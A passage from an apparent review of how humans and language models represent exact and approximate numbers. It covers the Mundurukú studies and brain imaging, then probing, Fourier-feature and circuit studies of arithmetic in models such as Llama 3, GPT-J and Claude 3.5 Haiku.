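It is less clear that the participants had stored two different representations of what they had learned. They might have estimated each approximate sum from its two numbers every time, and so had no memorised answer to translate. The experiment would then show that people use different strategies for the two tasks, and that only the exact task relies on memorised words.

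Not every exact answer depends on language. *Understanding dissociations in dyscalculia* attributes subtraction, which gives an exact result, to the same quantity system as approximation. *The residual calculation abilities of a patient with severe aphasia* describes a woman whose multiplication and division were severely impaired but who could still add and subtract fairly well. Her case fits the triple-code model's distinction between operations, but it counts against the simpler view that all exact numbers come from words and that magnitudes provide only rough ones.

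### What brain imaging adds

The 1999 study also included brain imaging, which Stanescu-Cosson and colleagues later reported more fully. They used the same two-choice addition task that Lemer and colleagues gave to BRI and LEC. Seven volunteers did it during functional MRI, which tracks changes in blood oxygen, and twelve did it while electrodes on their scalps recorded electrical activity.

The intraparietal sulci, a groove in each parietal lobe, were more active when the volunteers approximated. A left frontal region and the angular gyri, parietal regions close to these sulci, were more active when they calculated exactly. Difficulty doesn't easily explain the contrast, because the volunteers were equally fast and accurate on the two tasks. The different answer choices don't explain it either, because the electrical recordings diverged about 0.22 seconds after the sum appeared and the choices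 appeared only at 0.4 seconds. Until then the volunteers had seen the same sums in both tasks, so they must have been preparing to handle them differently.

However, when the exact sums involved larger numbers, activity rose in the same intraparietal regions that were more active during approximation. Stanescu-Cosson and colleagues concluded that the two networks work together on difficult problems, and they described the difference between the tasks as one of emphasis. All the parietal regions that were active during calculation were also active when the volunteers matched letters, so these regions aren't specific to numbers. Five of the seven volunteers individually showed more activity in the left intraparietal sulcus during approximation, but only three showed it in the right. Like a successful probe, activity in a region doesn't establish that the person needs that region to produce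 the answer.

### Arithmetic with few number words

*Core systems of number* (2004) reviews evidence that people share two basic number systems with other animals. One represents small numbers of objects precisely. The other, usually called the approximate number system, represents larger quantities with an uncertainty that grows in proportion to their size. If the approximate system doesn't depend on language, people with very few number words should be able to approximate as well as anyone else.

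Pica, Lemer and colleagues (2004), in *Exact and Approximate Arithmetic in an Amazonian Indigene Group*, tested 55 speakers of Mundurukú, a language of the Brazilian Amazon that has number words only up to five. These words are mostly approximate. Speakers used the word for five, which also means a handful, for five to nine dots, and they used it on only 28% of the trials that showed five.

The participants could nevertheless compare sets of 20 to 80 dots. Pica and colleagues estimated their Weber fraction, which measures imprecision relative to the size of a quantity, at 0.17, compared with 0.12 for ten French speakers. The participants were as accurate as the French speakers at adding two sets of dots and comparing the total with a third. The lowest-scoring group was right 80.7% of the time.

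For an exact task, Pica and colleagues showed up to eight dots going into a can and some coming out, then asked the participants whether none, one or two remained. They were almost always right when the can started with fewer than four dots, but only 49.6% of the time when it started with eight, where guessing would score 33.3%. The French speakers' scores hardly fell. A Weber fraction of 0.17 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.4 for a set of eight, which is enough for people to confuse eight with seven or nine. Pica and colleagues fitted the whole pattern of scores with an equation that subtracts one noisy magnitude from another.

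One approximate representation of number is therefore enough to explain how the Mundurukú speakers did both tasks. The French speakers had something more, which Pica and colleagues suspect is the habit of counting, because the Mundurukú speakers had a word for five but didn't use it to mean exactly five. Researchers still disagree about how people acquire exact numbers. Some developmental psychologists argue that approximate magnitudes can't supply the meanings of number words, and that children instead learn the first few from small sets of objects.

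Researchers also dispute whether dot tasks measure a sense of number, because a larger set usually covers more of the screen or has more closely packed dots. Pica and colleagues controlled for these cues in separate trials. Mundurukú speakers scored 88.3% when features such as dot size were equal in the two sets, and 76.3% when features such as total brightness were equal. Both scores were well above chance, so no single cue explains the speakers' success. But the difference suggests that visual cues affect the estimate. Pica and colleagues think that people may derive number from the area a set covers and the spacing of its dots.

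### What holds for people

People can make good coarse judgements about quantities without being able to produce the exact numbers, as N.A.U. did after his injury and the Mundurukú speakers did without a habit of counting. The evidence that exact arithmetic can survive without approximation is weaker, since it depends on a few patients, such as LEC, who had other impairments as well. Even if each ability can exist without the other, healthy adults probably combine them in much of their arithmetic. For example, Lemer and colleagues suggest that someone dividing 12 by 3 uses a rough estimate to guide their search of the multiplication table, and so might try 3 × 3 but not 3 × 9.

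## What errors and decoded activations show about number codes

Most of the evidence about people's number codes comes from their errors and response times. With language models, researchers can study errors and also decode the activations behind them. A magnitude code, in which nearby numbers are represented similarly, should make two numbers harder to compare the closer they are, and its errors should be close to the right answer. A digit code should instead produce errors in individual digits, such as 633 for 833, which can be far from the right answer.

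### Comparing numbers that are close together

Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026), in *Learning to Learn a Language*, found a distance effect like the human one in a model whose training data contained no real text. They trained a transformer with about 300 million parameters on 150 billion bytes of synthetic sequences. A different random program generated each sequence, so the model had to work out each sequence's rules from the sequence itself. They then kept the model's weights fixed and gave it thousands of lines, each containing two three-digit numbers and a label showing whether the second was larger. After 8,192 of these examples, the model labelled 97% of new pairs correctly when one number was half the other, but only 68% when their ratio was 14 to 15.

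Approximate addition showed the same pattern. The model had to judge whether the sum of two numbers exceeded a third, and its accuracy fell from 93% to 62% as the sum approached the third number. The third number was always larger than either addend and had as many digits as the sum, so the model couldn't succeed by looking at one addend or counting digits.

A model that compared only first digits would also show a distance effect, so these results don't clearly show a magnitude code. If one three-digit number is half another, their first digits always differ. At a ratio of 14 to 15, about 65% of pairs share a first digit, assuming the numbers are spread evenly. A first-digit model that guessed on those pairs would get about 68% right overall. For comparison, the last column below gives the scores for a model that uses a noisy logarithmic magnitude, with the noise set to match the easier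 result.

| Ratio of the two numbers | Observed | First digit only | Noisy magnitude |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 2 | 97% | 100% | 97% |
| 14 to 15 | 68% | 68% | 57% |

Two data points are too few to distinguish between the explanations, especially since a few careless errors would change the fit. But the distance effect clearly doesn't require a magnitude code.

The same model also learned an exact task, continuing the list 2, 3, 4, and so on. It reliably wrote the next number for numbers with three or more digits if nothing carried, four or more if there was one carry, and five or more if the carry crossed several nines. Carries happen once in every ten numbers and double carries once in every hundred, so the delays may just reflect how long it took for enough examples to appear. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich didn't examine the model's activations, so they can't say whether counting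 and comparison used the same code.

### An impossible remainder

Errors in exact outputs can also look approximate. The remainder when 1025 is divided by 57 is 56, since the largest multiple of 57 below 1025 is 969. When a user asked GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, for only this remainder, the model gave 59 a probability of 53% and 58 a probability of 46%. Both answers are impossible because a remainder after division by 57 must be less than 57.

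The user tried every number from 970 to 1025. GPT-4.1's most probable answer was usually within three of the correct one, and it was more accurate towards the lower end of the range. Most of these answers had a probability above 80%.

The answer 59 is weak evidence about the code, because it is close to 56 in value and differs from it in only one digit. A more useful case is 1018, which leaves a remainder of 49. GPT-4.1 put 60% on 52 and 40% on 53. Both answers are close to 49 in value but match neither of its digits, which is what a rough estimate would produce.

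The model may instead have subtracted exactly but got the multiple of 57 wrong. Subtracting 966 instead of 969 would give 59 for 1025 and 52 for 1018. But the same mistake would also have made the answers just above 969 wrong, and the model did better there. An estimate that drifts as the numbers increase fits the pattern better, though outputs alone can't confirm it.

Some impossible remainders don't look like estimates. Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, ranked 8 above the correct answer, 1, as the remainder of 15 divided by 7. Subtracting 7 from 15 once leaves 8, so the model may have stopped too early.

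### Errors in single digits

Errors follow a very different pattern when models add several numbers. According to *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2025), models asked for 132 + 238 + 324 + 139, which equals 833, are more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 831 or 834. Levy and Geva gave Llama 3 8B, a 2024 model from Meta, 5,000 sums of seven numbers, and most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. Across sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of its wrong answers had a single wrong digit, often not the last one. GPT-4o made similar errors on sums of 15 numbers.

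Noise in a magnitude code can't easily explain this. If the noise were large enough to make an error of 200 common, the model should give 632 and 634 about as often as 633, and only one error in ten should be a multiple of 10. If the model represents each digit separately, a mistake in the hundreds digit leaves the other two correct.

Tokenization doesn't explain the errors either, because Llama 3 has a single token for every number from 0 to 999 and so writes 833 in one step. But a wrong carry would also make the answer wrong by a multiple of 10. The errors are therefore good evidence that the model handles digits separately at some stage of the calculation, but not that it stores every number as digits.

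Levy and Geva also tested comparisons, using pairs of numbers that differ in only one digit. Llama 3 8B chose the larger number 94% of the time when the units differed, 97% when the tens differed and 92% when the hundreds differed. A magnitude code should have made pairs that differ in the hundreds, such as 121 and 821, the easiest. Digit-by-digit comparison could explain both this result and the distance effect in Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich's model. In Levy and Geva's pairs, only one digit differs however far apart the numbers are, whereas in ordinary pairs, close numbers more often share their first digit.

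*What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (2025) collected similarity ratings for pairs of numbers from six models. The ratings reflected both numerical distance and string edit distance, the number of character changes needed to turn one number into the other. This makes sense for models trained on text, where 911 can be a quantity or just a string of digits.

### Decoding a number's size

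*Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* trained linear probes on three 2023 models, two LLaMA-2 models and Mistral-7B, to predict the base-2 logarithm of each number in addition problems with 2- to 10-digit numbers. The predictions correlated strongly with the true values at every layer, but came within 1% of the true number less than half the time.

The high correlation is weak evidence of precision. Numbers with 2 to 10 digits vary so much in size that a probe could reach a correlation of about 0.995 from the number of digits alone, while typically being off by a factor of 1.8. In the first layer of LLaMA-2-7B, the probe gave similar predictions for numbers of the same length, but by layer 10 its predictions were much more precise. Small neural networks did no better as probes than linear ones, so modest nonlinearity doesn't recover the missing precision.

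An error of 1% is small enough for most coarse judgements, and just small enough to identify 46 exactly, since half a unit is 1.1% of 46. Identifying 4,600 requires an error below about 0.01%. The decoded value is therefore accurate enough to judge whether a sum is above a limit, but usually not accurate enough to state the sum.

The same researchers tested which information Mistral-7B uses to add. The model reads numbers one digit at a time, and at each digit a probe can decode the value of the number so far. At the second digit of 5678, it can decode 56. The researchers replaced the activation there with the one from the second digit of 9999, where a probe would decode 99. The model's answer to 5678 + 1234 then changed from 6912 to 7212, as if the first number were 5978. The replacement changed only the second digit, even though the new activation also contained the value 99. If the model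 had used that value, it would have treated 5678 as 9978.

Similarly, a probe could decode a number from the words after it, but patching those words' activations hardly changed the sum. The exception was the last token before the answer, where patching later layers did change the sum.

### Decoding individual digits

Levy and Geva recovered exact numbers by decoding each digit separately. Their circular probes place the digits 0 to 9 at equal intervals around a circle, so the target for digit $t$ is

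$$\text{circle}(t) = \left(\cos\frac{2\pi t}{10},\ \sin\frac{2\pi t}{10}\right)$$

The probe multiplies the activation $h$ by a matrix with two rows, which gives a point on a plane. Training adjusts the matrix to bring these points as close as possible to their targets. To decode a new number, the researchers measure the point's angle and find the nearest digit. Digits are 36 degrees apart, so the target for 7 is at 252 degrees. If the probe outputs (−0.4, −0.9), the angle is about 246 degrees, which corresponds to 6.8 and rounds to 7. Separate probes decode the hundreds, tens and units digits, which together give the whole number.

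Levy and Geva trained the probes on 1,800 of the numbers from 1 to 2,000 and tested them on the other 200. The base-10 probes recovered every digit of 91% of the numbers in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral-7B, averaged over all but the earliest layers. In Mistral's best layer, they made no errors. Base-5 probes recovered 67% and 72%, but probes for other small bases recovered no more than 16%. In Llama's best layer, the base-10 probes also recovered 68.6% of the numbers from "zero" to "fifty" written as words, although they were not trained on words.

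A circular probe for the whole number, with 2,000 positions on one circle, almost always failed. To give the right answer, it had to be within 0.09 degrees of the target angle, whereas a digit probe only has to be within 18 degrees. The whole-number probe's failure rules out a circular representation that precise, but a model could still have a rough magnitude code.

Digit codes and magnitude codes also arrange numbers differently. In the circular digit code, 9 is next to 0, so 900 and 0 have neighbouring hundreds digits even though they are far apart in size. A model with only this code could still compare numbers, but it would need a further step that gives the hundreds priority over the tens and the tens over the units. Other researchers describe similar repeating patterns as helices or Fourier features.

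Levy and Geva then checked whether Llama 3 8B uses the digit code. They gave it problems such as 375 + 0 and reversed the activation along the two directions of one digit's circle. This moves the digit to the opposite side of the circle, which adds or subtracts 5, so reversing the tens digit of 375 should make the model answer 325. The model gave exactly the intended number in 10% to 15% of cases, depending on the digit, and came close in about half. A linear edit aimed at a particular value succeeded less than 1% of the time.

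This is evidence that the digit code affects exact outputs, but the success rate is low. Levy and Geva had to amplify the reversed component 19-fold, and they acknowledge that the model may have other representations of the same number. The edit could have left those unchanged, or some of the information might have moved elsewhere before the edit.

### Logarithmic spacing and its use

If a model has a magnitude code, the code may not space numbers evenly. Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, studied this spacing with methods from psychophysics, the study of how perception relates to physical quantities. Weber's law states that the smallest difference someone can detect grows in proportion to the size of the quantity. A logarithmic code with constant noise would follow this law, because it puts 10 and 20 as far apart as 100 and 200.

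Cacioli put 26 numbers between 1 and 1,000 into short sentences, recorded the activations in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, and measured the distance between the activations for every pair of numbers. Cacioli then compared these distances with two predictions, $|a-b|$ for even spacing and $|\log a - \log b|$ for logarithmic spacing. The logarithmic prediction did better in all 16 of the later layers of both models. In Llama's best layers, its rank correlation with the measured distances was 0.93 to 0.96, compared with 0.51 to 0.69 for even spacing. Durations and physical distances also showed logarithmic spacing, as did numbers in a third model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct.

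Cacioli suggests that training data may explain this. Small integers were far more common than large ones in a sample of web text, and a system can represent common quantities more precisely by giving them more room. The result doesn't conflict with *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, despite that paper's title, because its linear probes predicted the logarithm of a number.

The experiment could easily have missed a digit code because it hardly tested the units digit. Of the 26 numbers, 15 was the only one above 10 that didn't end in zero. Cacioli found that size explained 55% to 63% of the variation in distances and the number of digits explained 8% to 15%, but a model can encode how many digits a number has without encoding which digits they are.

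Logarithmic spacing didn't reliably lead to good comparisons. In one task, the models compared quantities such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight". Llama's accuracy rose from 75.2% when the quantities differed by 5% to 89.2% when one was three times the other. Its estimated Weber fraction was 0.20, which is within the human range, though the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.04 to 0.36. Mistral had the same spacing, but its accuracy depended more on the absolute difference than on the ratio.

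Both models performed at chance when they compared durations or physical distances, even though their activations were spaced logarithmically. But these questions mixed units, such as a year and 200 days, and the models may have failed to convert them. Cacioli had planned to repeat the test with single units if this problem arose, but didn't, so the cause is unclear.

Cacioli tested more directly whether models use a logarithmic code for size in their comparisons, by training a probe to find a direction for logarithmic size, moving activations along it and measuring how much the comparisons changed. At layer 5 of Llama, where the logarithmic spacing was relatively weak, the edit changed the probability of an answer by 2.8 percentage points on average, about four times the effect of a random direction. At layer 23, where the spacing was strongest, the edit had hardly more effect than a random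 direction.

The geometry was clearest at a different layer from the one where the edit had the most effect. The model may still use the later representation, though. Cacioli fitted a direction in 4,096 dimensions to only 26 numbers, so many different directions would have fitted perfectly. An edit to the number's own tokens at layer 23 might also come too late. In Mistral-7B, patching a number's tokens stops affecting the sum after about layer 20, when the relevant information has moved to the last token.

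### The same number in different tasks

A number's position in activation space can change with context, although these experiments treat its representation as the same across tasks. In *The Representational Geometry of Number*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) studied the numbers 1 to 9 in the older models BERT and GPT-2, in Qwen2.5-7B, and in a version of Qwen2.5-7B with extra training on mathematics. They placed each number in sentences about quantities, comparisons, arithmetic, order, and properties such as being odd or prime. They recorded the activation at the number, mainly from a layer three quarters of the way through the model.

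Hu and colleagues found that the numbers kept nearly the same arrangement across tasks. After they rotated and rescaled one task's arrangement to match another's, the average mismatch was about 0.01, compared with 0.077 to 0.273 when they shuffled the numbers. But the arrangements lay along mostly different directions. In the mathematical model, the main directions for one task usually captured less than 20% of the variation in another, though related tasks, such as naming the next number and the previous one, overlapped more.

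Hu and colleagues also found that the direction separating odd from even numbers was 88.8 degrees from the direction for size, which they interpret as a sign that the model keeps the two properties separate. However, two unrelated directions in a space with 3,584 dimensions are typically within about a degree of perpendicular, so the angle alone doesn't show that training pushed them apart. The direction for prime numbers was 68.8 degrees from the direction for size. This clearer relationship probably arises because larger numbers are more often composite.

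Hu and colleagues did not test whether an experimenter could edit these representations independently. The same question applies to Juan and colleagues' matching arrangements for text and images. Hu and colleagues' sentences also already contained the number, so the recordings show how models represent a number in a sentence about comparison or addition, but not how they produce the answer.

### Comparisons that models don't state

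A model can contain the information for a correct coarse judgement and still give the wrong answer. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) asked seven open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to compare numbers written in different notations, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. After seeing one example, the models answered correctly between 50% and 70% of the time, while linear probes on their activations identified the larger number in 93.5% to 98.9% of cases. The models made no errors when both numbers used the same notation.

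Part of the gap probably comes from how the models interpreted the task. The probes learned from 8,000 labelled comparisons, whereas the models were given only one. Llama-2-7B always chose the number in the same position as the example's answer, and it switched positions when Yuchi and colleagues reversed the example. All the models improved with more examples, although the small ones still guessed when the numbers were very close. Even GPT-4.1, which scored 94.2% after one example, made more errors on close pairs.

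The probes may also have made comparisons that the models never made. Choosing the larger number only requires the sign of $\log a - \log b$, which a linear probe can compute if the last token contains both magnitudes separately. Yuchi and colleagues have some evidence against this. When two numbers differed by less than about 15%, the magnitudes decoded from the numbers were too noisy to rank them better than chance, but in four of the seven models, a probe trained directly on the comparison was still much more accurate. Those models had probably compared the numbers internally, or at least held more precise information than the decoded magnitudes.

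Further training closed most of the gap. Average accuracy rose from 57.3% to 91.6% with ordinary fine-tuning, and to 94.8% when Yuchi and colleagues also trained the activations to make the comparison easier to decode. This suggests that clearer internal comparisons can improve stated ones, although one model got slightly worse. But the extra training changed both the activations and how the model used them. Yuchi and colleagues didn't edit the internal comparison while a model was answering, so they can't tell whether the model relied on it.

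### What two decodable codes leave open

Decoding both a rough size and exact digits from the same model doesn't show that it has two independent codes. A number's digits determine its size, so a magnitude probe might partly be using a digit code. A linear probe could estimate size only imperfectly from the digit circles alone. Because 9 is next to 0 on the circle, the best linear prediction of a digit from its position has a correlation of only about 0.8 with the true digit. The more precise magnitude probes therefore probably use something besides these circles, but that could be another part of a digit code.

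Even if a model has both a digit code and a magnitude code, it might use the digit code for everything and never use the magnitude code. Correlations between activations and numbers are equally consistent with this possibility, with separate representations, and with the mixed case.

Existing interventions each cover only part of the question. Levy and Geva edited digits and looked at exact outputs, while Cacioli edited magnitude and looked at comparisons. A better experiment would make each edit separately and test both exact outputs and comparisons. For example, an experimenter could change the hundreds digit of 375 from 3 to 8, then ask the model to state the number and say whether it is above 600. If the model stated 875 but still judged the number to be below 600, its comparison would probably depend on something other than the edited digit code. The stated number would also show whether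 the edit had worked. Levy and Geva's edits produced the intended number at most 15% of the time, so an unchanged comparison would be weak evidence if the stated number hadn't changed either.

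## Tracing and disabling parts of arithmetic circuits

Levy and Geva edited the digits of a number in the prompt. Circuit studies go further and trace the steps from the prompt to the answer. Most examine addition, and several have found that the model computes a sum's approximate size separately from its last digit. The models studied all date from 2024 or earlier.

### Two paths to 95

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024, adds 36 and 59. Individual neurons are hard to interpret because most respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a substitute for the model's MLP layers. It is made of 30 million features, which are units that are rarely active and often respond to something recognisable. The researchers calculated how strongly the active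 features affected one another and the answer, then grouped similar features by hand.

To find out what a feature does in addition, researchers recorded its activity at the equals sign for all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. When this activity is plotted on a grid of the sums, a feature for totals near 92 appears as a diagonal band, and a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 appears as evenly spaced dots.

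For 36 + 59, the features formed two main paths. In the first, features for the numbers' approximate sizes activated a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which activated features for a sum near 92. In the second, features for the last digits activated a feature for adding a 6 to a 9, which activated features for a sum ending in 5.

Neither path can determine the answer alone, but together they can. If the first path narrows the sum to the ten numbers from 88 to 97, the second leaves only 95. The estimate only has to fall between 90 and 100, where 95 is the closest number ending in 5. An estimate of 89 would give 85.

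The estimate also replaces the carry. The tens digits of 36 and 59 only show that the sum is between 80 and 98, so a sum ending in 5 could be 85 or 95. A child would choose between them by carrying the 1 from 6 + 9 = 15, but the model can use the fact that 36 is well above 30 and 59 is almost 60.

The step that pairs a 6 with a 9 may look unnecessary, but a simple unit can't detect a sum directly. Suppose a unit adds up a fixed contribution from each digit and becomes active when the total $f$ is positive. Then

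$$f(1,4) + f(2,3) = f(1,3) + f(2,4)$$

because both sides contain the same four contributions. A unit that is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must therefore also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, which don't add up to 5. The model gets around this by first detecting particular pairs, much as people memorise a table of one-digit sums.

### Suppressing each path

In companion work, the same team suppressed groups of features in the original model by setting them to the negative of their usual activity. Suppressing the feature for the last digit of 36 shut down the last-digit path but left the other path mostly intact, including the features for a sum near 92. Suppressing the features for the approximate size of either number had the opposite effect.

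This double dissociation between two sets of internal features is good evidence that the paths run in parallel. It doesn't show a double dissociation between tasks, because the model's only task was to state the sum.

Suppressing the final 6 made the model confidently answer 98, which still had the correct tens digit. Suppressing the final 9 made it answer 91. Adding the remaining digit to itself would explain the 8 in the first answer (9 + 9 = 18) but not the 1 in the second (6 + 6 = 12).

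The answer 98 also fits the label "near 92" slightly poorly, because the closest number to 92 that ends in 8 is 88. The features may be centred closer to 95, or the first path may supply a tens digit of 9 rather than an estimate. We can't tell which from one problem.

The model uses the last-digit path for dates as well as sums. Lindsey and colleagues found the same feature for adding 6 and 9 active in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. A change of three years is too small to flip most before-or-after judgements, so this edit isn't a good test of them.

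When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had got 95, it described the method taught in schools, including the carried 1. But it had produced 95 using the same features as before. They propose that the model learned to describe arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training data, but developed its method of adding in a different way during training. A model's report that it estimated a quantity, or calculated it exactly, is therefore poor evidence of the mechanism it used.

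The tracing method gave satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and it takes the model's attention patterns as given. The study shows that a model can add in this way, but not how often it does.

### Long waves for size, short waves for remainders

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, had already found a similar division in GPT-2-XL, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion parameters. They trained it further on sums of two numbers up to 260, until it got 99.7% of new sums right, and then converted the residual stream into a prediction after every layer. Between layers 20 and 30, the predictions were mostly wrong but often within 10 of the right answer, so the model approximated the sum before computing it exactly.

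Each layer's output raises or lowers the score of every number the model could write. Plotting these scores against the numbers from 0 to 520 gives a curve, which Fourier analysis splits into waves. A wave with a period of 520 rises and falls once over the whole range, so it raises the scores of numbers of about the right size. A wave with a period of 10 raises the scores of numbers with the right last digit, and one with a period of 2 raises the scores of either even or odd numbers.

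The researchers' main example was 15 + 93 = 108. The table below is a simplified version with three waves of equal strength, all of which peak at 108:

| Candidate answer | Period 520 | Period 10 | Period 2 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 108 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 109 | 1.00 | 0.81 | −1.00 | 0.81 |
| 118 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.99 |
| 158 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.82 |

Without the long wave, 108, 118 and 158 would tie, and the model would make errors of 10 or 50. The model needs the short waves to distinguish 108 clearly from 109. Even with all three waves, 118 scores almost as high as 108, so a real model needs stronger long waves, or more of them.

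Zhou and colleagues tested this by filtering the waves out of the layers' outputs. They removed either the low frequencies, with periods longer than about 10.4, or the high frequencies, which are all the rest. The model's accuracy on new sums then fell to these levels:

| Layers filtered | Low frequencies removed | High frequencies removed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attention only | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| MLP only | 35.9% | 98.1% |
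| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

The errors matched what the simplified example predicts. Removing low frequencies from the MLP layers caused errors of 10, 50 and 100 but left the last digit correct. Removing high frequencies from the attention layers caused errors smaller than 6.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the MLP layers mainly approximate the sum, while the attention layers mainly work out remainders, such as whether the sum is even. The claim about the MLP layers is well supported, but the one about the attention layers is less clear. Removing high frequencies from the MLP layers lowers accuracy by less than two percentage points when the attention layers are intact, but by about 51 points when high frequencies have already been removed from the attention layers. The MLP layers must therefore also carry information about remainders, which can partly make up for what the attention layers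 have lost.

These filters separate two contributions to an exact output. The researchers didn't ask the model any coarse questions, such as whether 108 is above 60. If the model used the number it writes to answer that question, errors smaller than 6 shouldn't affect its answer, but errors of 50 sometimes should. However, the filters target the scores of number tokens, so a coarse judgement could depend on parts of the activation that they don't change.

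A model can also produce exact sums almost entirely by estimating. When Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2-XL on addition without first training it on ordinary text, it developed no distinct high-frequency waves. It still got 94.4% of sums right, and many of its errors were off by one. The model behaves as if it computes a single noisy estimate that is usually precise enough to round to the correct sum.

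GPT-2-small, which has 124 million parameters, reached only 54% accuracy when trained to add from scratch, but 100% in all five runs when the researchers gave it the number embeddings of a model already trained on text. Embeddings are the vectors that represent tokens at the input. Training on text had made these ones vary with periods of 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, so they encoded remainders before the model learned to add.

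### The helix and the Clock algorithm

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, tried to explain how such waves combine. They studied sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, a 2021 model, and in the later models Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They modelled the residual stream at a number $a$ as

$$h_a = C\left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{2},\ \ldots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{100},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{100}\right]^{T}$$

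The first entry traces a line along which numbers increase steadily. The other eight form four circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. With a single circle, the numbers would wind around the line like a spiral staircase, so the researchers call the shape a helix. The matrix $C$ places the helix in the residual stream.

To add two numbers, the model could add their angles on each circle, as if turning the hand of a clock. Neel Nanda and colleagues had earlier found this method, now known as the Clock algorithm, in small transformers trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around after reaching a limit. For 36 + 59 it works like this:

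| Part of the helix | 36 | 59 | Sum | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Line | 36 | 59 | 95 | about 95 |
| Circle of period 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95, or 195 |
| Circle of period 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | ends in 5 |
| Circle of period 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | multiple of 5 |
| Circle of period 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | odd |

In principle the line or the largest circle could give the answer alone, but the smaller circles tolerate larger errors, as they did for Levy and Geva's probes. A five-degree error would change the number read from the circle of period 100 but not the last digit read from the circle of period 10.

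Kantamneni and Tegmark traced how GPT-J, which has 28 layers, adds two numbers. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for the two numbers to the last token. MLP layers 14 to 18 build the helix for their sum, and MLP layers 19 to 27 convert it into scores for the answer. With only about 1% of the neurons, the model still solved 80% of the problems it could solve before the edit.

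To test whether the model uses the helix, they ran it on one sum, such as 12 + 59, and patched in the activation for 36 at the first number. They then repeated this with simplified reconstructions of that activation and measured how much each one raised the score of the new answer:

| What they patched in | Rise in the score of the new answer |
| --- | --- |
| The full activation | 8.34 |
| The helix | 7.21 |
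| The four circles without the line | 6.83 |
| The nine directions of greatest variation | 6.13 |
| A smooth polynomial curve | 3.09 |

The helix recovered 86% of the full effect with only nine numbers, and removing it did about as much damage as removing the entire activation. This is strong evidence that GPT-J uses the helix to add. The evidence for the Clock algorithm is weaker, because Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate the step that adds the angles. They suspect the model uses identities such as $\cos(x+y) = \cos x\cos y - \sin x\sin y$. The helix for the sum also mattered less in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models. They accept that the Clock algorithm may be only one of several methods a model uses together.

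Leaving out the line made little difference. However, the circle of period 100 also carries rough size, since 40 is closer to 50 on it than to 80, except where the circle closes and 99 sits next to 0. The helix therefore contains two versions of the coarse information, and this comparison removes only one, so the result doesn't show that rough size hardly matters for addition.

The line also encodes more than magnitude. GPT-J's representations of numbers jump sharply at 100 along the main direction in which they vary, so the model represents three-digit numbers differently from two-digit ones.

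Kantamneni and Tegmark also tried other tasks, including dividing a number by 5 and dropping the remainder. This is a little like a coarse judgement, because 35 and 39 give the same answer. The smooth curve recovered 83% of the full effect on this task, as much as the helix did, but only 37% on addition.

The smooth curve also recovered 90% of the effect when the task was to tell odd numbers from even ones, though a smooth curve should carry almost no information about that. The full effect was small in this task, but it is still risky to read much into the differences between tasks, or to conclude from them that the model relies on rough size when a task needs less precision.

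### A circuit for each digit

The digit codes that Levy and Geva decoded suggest another way to add, by handling each digit separately without estimating the sum. The most direct evidence for this comes from *Modular Arithmetic*, in which Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons that respond to the calculation at a single digit position. For example, 157 + 431 and 237 + 361 both require 7 + 1 in the units. A neuron that responds similarly to all such problems, and differently to others, probably helps calculate the units digit.

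They then transferred the activity of these neurons from one problem to another. When Llama 3 8B was about to answer 347 + 231 = 578, they set its units-digit neurons to their activity for 261 + 512 = 773. The model answered 573, which combines the first two digits of 578 with the last digit of 773.

Across 200 pairs of additions, the edit produced exactly the intended answer this often:

| Model | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
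| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |

Tokenization doesn't explain these results, because all three models write a three-digit number as one token. The edits were fairly broad, though. In Llama 3 8B, about 60% of the MLP neurons in each layer belonged to one of the digit circuits, and the researchers reported results for whichever selection threshold worked best. Changing the units digit sometimes changed the tens digit too.

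A transformer can learn to add without estimating the sum. Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, found that a one-layer model trained only on addition split the task into parallel streams, one for each digit.

### Carries and looking one digit ahead

Independent digit circuits would get many sums wrong, because a carry from one digit changes the next. Baeumel and colleagues left carries out of their main experiments, then tested them separately. They again started from 347 + 231 = 578, but replaced the activity of the units neurons with their activity on 347 + 415, where 7 + 5 = 12. If those neurons also controlled the carry, the answer should have become 582. Instead, the probability of answers like 572 increased most, so some other part of the model probably handles the carry.

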